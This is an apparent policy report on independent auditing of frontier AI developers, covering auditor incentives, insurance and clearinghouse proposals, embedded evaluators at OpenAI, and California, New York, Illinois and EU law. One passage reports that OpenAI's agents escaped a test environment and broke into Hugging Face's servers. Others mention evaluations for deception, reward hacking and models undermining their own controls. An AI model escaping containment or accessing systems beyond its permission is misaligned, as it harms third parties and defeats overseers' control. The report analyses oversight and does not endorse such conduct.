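| Equator Principles | Four large American banks | Probably political and legal pressure | Criticism from campaigners |
| INPO | No operator of a commercial reactor | – | Loss of insurance that requires membership |
| Anthropic's own safety policy | Anthropic, which dropped its general promise to pause | Rivals would carry on without it | No formal penalty |

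An AI developer would be most tempted to leave a certification scheme when an audit found a serious problem. Suppose the audit in the worked example delays the model by only two weeks. The developer joins because it gains US$220 million and pays US$160 million for the audit and the delay. The auditor then finds that the model's safeguards against biological weapons do not work, and repairs will take two more months. Waiting for the repairs would cost the developer US$600 million, while leaving would cost it US$220 million, unless customers or governments punished it for leaving after a bad result.

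The rules for leaving a scheme therefore matter as much as the rewards for joining. A scheme could require several months' notice, keep members bound by any finding made before they left, and publish the reason for an unfinished audit. Customers could require certification in multi-year contracts, so that a developer that left the scheme would lose their business at once. Developers would find it harder to accept such terms when joining, but without them a member could leave as soon as an audit found something serious.

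## Who chooses and pays the auditor

A developer that could leave a scheme after a bad audit can also make one less likely by choosing its auditor. Forest owners hire FSC's certifiers, fishing fleets hire MSC's, and each signatory of the White House accord is to hire its own outside auditor. California's law on verifiers forbids fees that depend on the result, which rules out the crudest pressure, but other pressures can soften an audit even if everyone involved is honest.

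### How an honest audit turns lenient

Suppose, as an invented example, that a model's safeguards are borderline and that each of five qualified auditors has a 30 per cent chance of passing it, independently of the others. A developer that hires one at random has a 30 per cent chance of a pass. If the developer can sound out all five before it signs a contract, the chance that at least one would pass the model is 1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup>, or about 83 per cent, even if the auditor it hires gives a sincere opinion.

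Auditors also want to be hired again. Six companies signed the accord, so an evaluator that loses one of them as a client loses a sixth of that market, and the other five may hear how strict the evaluator was. This pressure can bias auditors without their noticing. In *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore described an experiment in which people played auditors for either the buyer or the seller of a company. Their valuations favoured their own side, even when the researchers paid them to be impartial.

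A client can also agree to an audit that doesn't cover its problems. In 2021 New York City passed a law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, and the Center for Democracy and Technology cites evidence that the law was too narrow to change much of what employers did. It covers only tools that largely replace human judgement, and employers decide whether theirs qualify. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in 2024 and found that 18 had published audits. Outsiders could not tell how many of the rest had broken the law and how many had decided it did not apply to them.

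### The experiment in Gujarat

The strongest evidence on these pressures comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Plants there with a high potential to pollute had to choose and pay a private firm each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment on 473 of these plants. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers changed the auditor's position in four ways:

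- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid every auditor a fixed fee from a common pool.
- They sent independent technical staff to repeat a random sample of the readings.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, the auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust in the air), while independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. About half of all plants were therefore over the limit but reported as compliant.

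Auditors working under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to report a plant as compliant when it was not. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully when the plant was not paying them. Incentives therefore explain the false reports better than the dishonesty of a few firms does. In response, the plants cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

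The researchers tested the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much random assignment would achieve without the re-checks. The Gujarat audits also had advantages that AI evaluations lack. Pollution limits were numerical, a second engineer could repeat a reading, and the regulator could close a plant. AI evaluators often have to rely on judgement, and the company may update the model after they test it. To re-check their work, a second team would need the same access to the same version and an agreed standard to judge it against.

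### Who pays for factory inspections

Audits of factories that supply foreign brands show a similar pattern on a larger scale. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of nearly 6,000 suppliers. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. Audit teams also reported fewer violations if they had visited the supplier before, had less experience or training, or were all men.

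These researchers studied existing audits and did not assign auditors at random, so some of the difference may reflect the kind of supplier that pays for its own audit. Their finding on payment still agrees with the one from Gujarat.

The other findings create a dilemma for AI. An auditor who returns every year may become too comfortable with the client, but a new one could need months to understand a developer's systems. Changing auditors often would exhaust the small supply of people with enough experience, and less experienced teams also reported fewer violations.

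### Compulsory insurance

Most current proposals for licensed verifiers, including the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the US House of Representatives, would let AI developers choose and pay the body that certifies them. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar and fellow of the Institute for Law & AI, compares this with the competition between credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. He would take the choice of auditor away from the developer.

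Supporters of private verifiers often cite Underwriters Laboratories, whose customers pay for its tests. Weil replies that it began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who wanted honest tests because they lost money when buildings burned.

Weil would require AI developers to carry liability insurance. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay their claims. The insurer would assess the developer with its own specialists or hire an independent evaluator, who would be working for someone who loses money if the assessment is too generous. The insurer could make cover conditional on the developer fixing problems, and reassess the risk after a new frontier training run or a decision to release a model's weights. It would charge more for a model that was hard to evaluate, so a developer could lower its premium by being more open.

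This arrangement fits frequent, moderate losses best. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States US$16 trillion, and accepts that no private insurer could cover an AI disaster on that scale. Federal terrorism insurance, which Weil cites as a model for public support, caps total payouts at US$100 billion a year, less than 1 per cent of the COVID-19 estimate. Because an insurer's own losses are capped, its premium would hardly reflect the risk of the rarest catastrophes.

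Weil would make insurers publish their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones. Developers would share the cost of a catastrophe that any of them caused, much as nuclear operators do. Courts could award punitive damages after a near miss. Weil adds that many precautions against insurable losses, such as containing models securely during tests, also reduce the risk of a catastrophe. That is plausible for AI agents breaking into computer systems, but less so for models helping people make biological weapons, which might produce no insurance claims for years.

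In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) is more hopeful about pricing. The US government already requires insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter wants it to do the same for the most severe AI risks. Insurers would at least have to state their assumptions, though nobody could check their estimates against past losses.

According to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, a more basic obstacle is that insurers cannot see which models their customers use or whether the promised controls exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify such controls. To judge a frontier developer, an insurer would need the same inside access as an auditor.

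The companies could also insure each other, as American nuclear operators do. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer, funded by the AI companies, that would enforce standards and have members review each other's incidents. Dattani co-founded AIUC, which could gain from such a market. A mutual would have few members, all competitors, and a company might suspect that a rival had set its premium high to slow it down.

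### A clearinghouse for auditors

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, proposes a system closer to the Gujarat reform. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors against minimum standards and assign them to audits, and companies that opted in would pay fees to support the system. Tech Policy Press published a similar plan, in which a non-profit fund would choose and pay the assessors and could also accept philanthropic donations.

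A developer in such a scheme could not choose its own auditor, and an auditor would not lose work by being strict. But Gujarat's audits were compulsory, whereas the clearinghouse's fee is voluntary, so a developer that disliked its auditors could stay out. There would also be few auditors to choose from at first, and if only two teams could examine a particular risk, a developer would have an even chance of guessing which one would come.

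The Federation argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and weakened their expertise, so it proposes giving the technical work to private auditors. But officials would still run the clearinghouse, so a government that wanted to favour or punish a company could influence which auditor that company got.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | What a lenient checker risks |
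|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The developer | The developer | Its reputation |
| Gujarat reform | Random assignment | A common pool | A failed re-check and, in the second year, lower pay |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer | The developer, through its premium | Paying claims, up to the limit of its cover |
| Federal clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Companies that opt in | Its accreditation |

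The Center for Democracy and Technology's warnings about third-party assessment suggest three tests for these arrangements. An assessment should examine how the most serious harm could happen, cover the harms that affect people most, and protect the public more than it protects the company. Weil's plan does well on the last test because an insured developer gets no legal immunity, but worse on the first because premiums leave out the rarest disasters. A clearinghouse could do well on all three only if it also set the scope of each audit, because the developer could otherwise give even a randomly chosen auditor a narrow brief.

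### Problems that a new payer would not solve

METR's policy has been to take no fees from developers for its evaluations, but it depends on developers for access and, as with its report on GPT-5, sometimes for permission to publish. A developer that doesn't pay an evaluator can still decide which models, documents and employees the evaluator has access to, and what it may publish.

The shortage of qualified people would also remain. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has supported much of the research on catastrophic AI risk. An evaluator can therefore be independent of the companies and still not seem neutral to the companies' allies. If officials excluded everyone with such ties, they would lose some of the most experienced people.

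Experienced people also move between evaluators and developers. Beth Barnes, for example, worked at OpenAI before founding METR. These moves spread knowledge, but an evaluator who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Banning such moves would discourage some people from becoming evaluators.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and it asked METR to investigate. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI and that Balesni also worked on OpenAI's investigation.

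The researchers published a letter about their dismissals on 8 October. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had verbally given the reason as how Korbak had communicated with METR, and added, "Talking to METR was my job." Wang was told that the reason was access to an executive's email. Wang said that OpenAI had granted the access for recruiting and that its IT staff had not acted on a request to remove it. Balesni believed that the company had dismissed all three for putting safety above its near-term interests. The researchers also denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to a news site.

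OpenAI gives a different account. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes the company as saying that a thorough investigation found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes a company statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI gave no further details in public, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

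Under either account, the case matters for auditing because evaluators learn much of what they know from employees, who will say less if they think they could be fired for speaking frankly. Companies also have a legitimate interest in protecting secrets, so both sides would be safer with a written agreement stating in advance what staff may tell an auditor. American law forbids the officers and directors of listed companies to mislead or coerce their financial auditors, but the White House accord contains no similar rule.

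### Evaluators inside OpenAI

The letter warned that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or restricting outside auditors. OpenAI did not end that work. On 16 November, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that staff from METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would examine OpenAI's safety work from the inside. The rules for the assessors cover secure on-site access, disputes, conflicts of interest, conversations with employees, cooling-off periods and publication.

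The access is narrower than Sam Altman promised on 12 September, when he followed a similar pledge from Anthropic by offering outside evaluators the same access as employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but finds that the programme does not meet that pledge, though it plausibly meets the accord. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers agree that it falls far short. There is no evidence that the dismissals caused the restrictions.

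The terms also differ between assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week, on-site review of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (finding a way to score well without doing the task as intended). Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, during training, in tests and when employees use them.

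Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. This would let readers see what Apollo could not examine, making it harder to present a narrow review as a full audit.

California could eventually require developers of the most powerful systems to admit embedded evaluators. Governor Newsom asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether to do so and whether the state should define an adequate audit, according to Johnson (2026), in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. Under such a requirement, developers could no longer refuse access altogether, but the state would still have to decide who chose the evaluators.

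## How private rules become public law

Legislators often adopt a rule after a private body has tried it out, but they can also cite the private rule as a reason to pass no law. American politicians have done both with frontier AI. Seven weeks after six companies promised in the White House accord to hire outside auditors, a report for California's governor recommended making independent checks compulsory.

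### Four mechanisms and three pathways

*Unbundling the Regime Complex* (Green and Auld, 2016) identifies four ways private rules affect public ones. A private scheme can incubate an idea until governments are ready for it, as MSC did with outside audits of fisheries before the FAO guidelines of 2005 called for them. It can reframe a problem, as FSC did when it turned a dispute over tropical logging into a question of how well companies manage any forest. It can spread public rules beyond the reach of the body that wrote them, as the Equator Principles do with IFC's standards. A law can also incorporate a private standard by reference, giving it legal force without copying it out. American states do this when they adopt the private electrical code that the steel-conduit makers tried to influence.

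Auld and Green (2012), in an earlier draft with the same title, explain why governments might need this help. Existing rules and institutions constrain new rules, so officials tend to build on what they already have. A private body has more freedom to start afresh, and its approach can remain in a "repository" until the politics change.

*Governing AI through ethical standards* (Graeme Auld, Ashley Casovan, Amanda Clarke and Benjamin Faveri, 2022) describes three ways private groups approach the state. Some write rules to fend off regulation by showing that no law is needed. Others push the state to adopt a standard they have helped to shape. A third group tries to lead by setting a more ambitious example that changes how everyone understands the problem. Auld and colleagues thought that most work on ethical standards for AI at the time aimed at state adoption, which could give the earliest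 standards a lasting advantage.

All three pathways now exist in frontier AI. METR and Anthropic led in 2023, METR by proposing safety frameworks and Anthropic by publishing one that no government had required. Amodei is pushing by asking legislators to turn Anthropic's voluntary steps into law. The White House accord looks more like fending off regulation, since Trump presented it as a reason to let companies police themselves. Anthropic signed the accord too, so one company can follow several pathways at once.

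### What California took from the companies

California's legislature first tried to go further than the companies had. SB 1047, which it passed in 2024, would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them, be able to shut them down promptly and undergo yearly outside audits (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). The bill also included bans on deployment and a dedicated regulatory board, according to Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026).

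Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it was not based on an empirical study of AI systems and their abilities, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. He then convened a group of experts, which reported in June 2025. Senator Scott Wiener drew on their recommendations in a new version of another bill, SB 53, which he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed SB 53 that September, and it has applied since January 2026.

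California's SB 53 requires developers with more than US$500 million in annual revenue to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". It must explain how the company sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, which safeguards it applies, how it protects unreleased model weights and who is responsible internally. These are the main elements of the frameworks companies were already publishing. Lawfare describes the law as formalising the practices of a few developers such as Anthropic. Companies must also review and update their frameworks every year, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*.

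The companies' example may also have limited what the law requires. According to another analysis for the California State Assembly, SB 53 prescribes no particular standards. A developer must disclose whether and how it manages catastrophic risks, those that could cause more than 50 deaths or US$1 billion in damage, but the law sets no limit on how much risk is acceptable. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weaker provisions to lobbying by the technology industry.

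SB 53 still adds duties that no company had to accept before. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger. Before releasing a model, they must publish a report on its intended uses and restrictions, the results of their risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators (Future of Privacy Forum, *California’s SB 53*). The law also protects whistleblowers. Large developers must send the office summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose (*What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*).

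Under the law, a large developer can also be liable for breaking its own framework. Anthropic once finished a round of safety tests three days late and disclosed the delay, with no legal consequence. The same lapse today could lead to a penalty of up to US$1 million if the company's framework still contained the deadline. A developer can avoid this risk by promising less, because the law lets it change its framework as long as it publishes the new text and its reasons. Within two months of the law taking effect, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause. It cited its rivals' conduct, so the law may have played no part.

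The US$1 million penalty is also small. The hypothetical developer that loses US$300 million with each month of delay would lose that much in about two and a half hours.

### The first year of SB 53

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, November 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study of how to put SB 53 into practice, describes an "evidence dilemma". Officials who act too soon may entrench a bad policy, while those who wait may leave people unprotected. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions and gives the state some means of checking what they say, so that later laws can rest on better evidence.

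The study is a guide for officials and does not measure whether companies are complying. The basic questions it discusses include which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework must be, and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. The level of detail matters most for enforcement, since a vague promise is hard to break. Singer and colleagues also think California will need better evaluators, fuller reporting of serious incidents and a response to AI that automates its own research.

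Outsiders will find it hard to judge the law for themselves because incident reports are exempt from public records requests and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only an anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027. This system is closer to INPO's confidential ratings than to FSC's public certificates, although here a public agency holds the information.

People as well as ideas are moving between the state and the companies. One contributor to the study has since joined the Office of Emergency Services. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led Newsom's expert group, has joined Anthropic. Dean Ball, who proposed private certification with protection from lawsuits, advised on the study and is now at OpenAI.

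California's latest recommendations would have the state rely much less on trusting AI developers. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced them on 18 November. The state would set baseline standards for all developers and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It could order a company to shut down a model in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors without human input. Gillian Hadfield, who proposed licensed private regulators for AI, was one of the four experts who advised on the recommendations.

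The proposals are not law yet. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so a new governor will have to take them up. Moses notes that California bills usually take effect the following January, and that a faster start needs a two-thirds vote, a budget measure or emergency powers.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows the same model as SB 53. *New York RAISE Act*, published by The Paypers in November 2026, reports that the law will apply from 1 January 2027 to developers with more than US$500 million in annual revenue. They will have to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

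The European Union reached a similar result in a different way. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The European Commission had independent experts draft a code of practice, published in July 2025, that explains how to do this. Signing the code is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Developers that decline to sign, as Meta did, must prove compliance in some other way.

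| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Taken from company frameworks | Thresholds, safeguards, security measures, internal governance | A published framework on similar lines | The same elements, plus a decision on whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
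| Maximum fine | US$1 million per violation | US$1 million, then US$3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Under the European code, a signatory should go ahead with a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. This keeps a part of the early frameworks that American legislators left out, and it resembles the promises to stop that Anthropic and OpenAI first made in 2023. The company still writes the criteria for acceptable risk, but the Commission can question them. A developer with yearly revenue of US$20 billion could face a fine of up to US$600 million.

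The code also requires every signatory to assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. That is probably why OpenAI, which had dropped persuasion from its voluntary framework, covers manipulation in its separate document for Californian and European rules. The same document shows how a private policy can spread public rules, since a company that writes one set of procedures for all its models also applies them in countries without such a law.

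The law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that Illinois's SB 315, signed in July, is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The companies that signed the White House accord are due to hire auditors by the end of 2026, so they could have more than a year of voluntary audits before the compulsory audits begin. The methods those auditors adopt will probably shape the compulsory audits.

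A developer could not opt out of these audits after a bad result, but the audits may share a weakness with those of Responsible Care. If each company writes the framework that its auditor uses, a company with weak promises could still pass. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the Illinois law with California's and New York's as laws built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

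Private standards may eventually have more legal weight in Europe than under SB 53. The AI Act lets developers use adherence to "harmonised" standards, which private standards bodies write at the Commission's request, as evidence that they comply. On standards, SB 53 requires only that a framework describe how the company approaches national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", which could include the Frontier Model Forum's advice. A developer that explained why it did not follow that advice would apparently still satisfy this requirement.

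### Do voluntary schemes delay laws?

Chemical companies offer a fairly clear case of a voluntary code helping to delay regulation. After the attacks of September 2001, Senator Jon Corzine proposed a law on security at chemical plants, and a Senate committee approved it unanimously in July 2002. The industry's trade association, which had just added a security code to Responsible Care, lobbied against the bill, and it never reached a vote on the Senate floor. Congress did not give the government power to regulate plant security until 2006. By then the association supported a federal law, partly because members following the code were paying for precautions that other companies avoided.

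The order of events in September 2026 matters for the White House accord. A bipartisan group in the Senate was drafting a bill to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). But by 16 September the chance of passing anything before the midterm elections was already "essentially shut" (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress' AI safety window is closing*). Around the same time, the Senate blocked a Republican's "kill switch" bill (The Express Tribune, 2026, *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*).

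On the morning of 29 September, hours before the accord appeared, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that negotiations between Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the commerce committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar had stalled. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the election.

Later that day the Democrat Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single objection can stop. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), the bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours for incidents that threatened national security.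 Cruz objected that the bill gave too much power to the board and the department, and that a federal law must also deal with the patchwork of state laws. He also wanted a role for "independent judges".

The deadlock came before the accord and had other causes, but the accord made inaction easier to defend. When House Speaker Mike Johnson faced calls for regulation that afternoon, he praised the industry's "robust internal controls" and committed to no legislation. Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked whether companies heading for some of the largest stock market listings in history would put restraint ahead of their share price.

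The accord may also help shape a later law. On the day of the signing, the Republican senator Thom Tillis suggested a certification modelled on international standards for quality management. Legislators who take up that idea will have the companies' four commitments, with their omissions, as a ready-made draft. This influence may last longer than any delay the accord causes, as it did in California, where legislators moved quickly once they had a model that the leading companies could accept. SB 53 became law two years after Anthropic's first framework, whereas the EU Timber Regulation took effect twenty years after the founding of FSC.

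### Federal law and the states

Under the American constitution, a federal law can override, or pre-empt, state laws on the same subject. Congress can set a minimum and let states go further, or it can impose a single national rule. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, largely because the ban would have put nothing in place of those laws. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and Moses lists California's among its targets. The department can sue, but only Congress or the courts can override a state's law.

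Later proposals in Congress have combined pre-emption with federal duties. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, which a safety group criticised for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its co-sponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that it would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on the developer's size. The bill would therefore put the main features of the state laws into federal law.

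*The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a federal law is worth having only if it overrides state laws, because a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing. The patchwork is fairly mild now. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* sees an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, and a developer can meet both California's and New York's reporting deadlines by following the stricter one in each case. The objection will be stronger if Illinois requires one kind of audit, California requires another, and several states claim the power to shut down the same model.

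### The case for private standards

Mueller and Yoo (2025) argue in *Taking Standards Seriously* that private bodies should write most of the detailed rules for AI, with the government in the background. Somebody will have to write precise specifications, whether legislators, judges or engineers, and they think the useful question is who would do it best. They warn against comparing private standards with an ideal regulator that does not exist. Regulators that answer to voters tend to be slow, while the people who know a technology best often have interests of their own.

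Governments have a poor record of choosing technical standards. In the 1990s the American government promoted the Clipper Chip, which would have given the police a way into encrypted communications, but a researcher found serious security flaws and few people adopted it. If a specification is compulsory, every company has to follow its mistakes until officials correct them. A regulator can avoid this by setting only the required result, as with limits on air pollution, but most AI risks are hard to reduce to a number. If the law is vague, small firms without specialists have to guess what it requires.

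Private standards can compete, and users can drop the weaker ones. Many people expected Bluetooth to connect home devices to the internet until Wi-Fi proved faster and reached further. Tim Berners-Lee and other web pioneers tired of the slow pace at one standards body and founded another, which helped the web spread. Different industries can try different rules for AI at the same time, and successful rules can cross borders without a treaty. Government would still punish companies that falsely claimed to follow a standard and stop rivals from using one to collude.

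Mueller and Yoo accept that companies may ignore standards that cost them money, but argue that the threat of regulation gives companies a reason to act first. They cite a study by John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett (2000), which found that American companies cut toxic emissions more in states where environmental groups were stronger. Ordinary law also helps, since a court may treat compliance with a respected standard as evidence of reasonable care. A company that moved to a laxer standards body would risk a public backlash.

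This argument is strong for standards that make products work together. A laptop that ignores the Wi-Fi standard cannot connect, so its maker loses customers. But a developer that skips a safeguard against biological weapons may lose nothing and release its model sooner. For such safeguards, the argument depends almost entirely on the threat of regulation. The federal threat was weak in September 2026, and Trump defended self-regulation by calling technology leaders "outstanding people."

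The objection to rigid rules also applies poorly to existing laws. SB 53 sets no technical specification that could become outdated, and companies can revise their frameworks as they learn. The objection is stronger against California's proposal for state-written baseline standards, which officials would have to keep updating as models change every few months.

Mueller and Yoo's argument also gives supporters of private standards a reason to oppose some forms of federal pre-emption. While Congress is deadlocked, the pressure on companies to keep voluntary promises comes mainly from the states and the European Union. If a federal law replaced state laws with weaker duties, companies would also have less to fear from breaking the voluntary rules.
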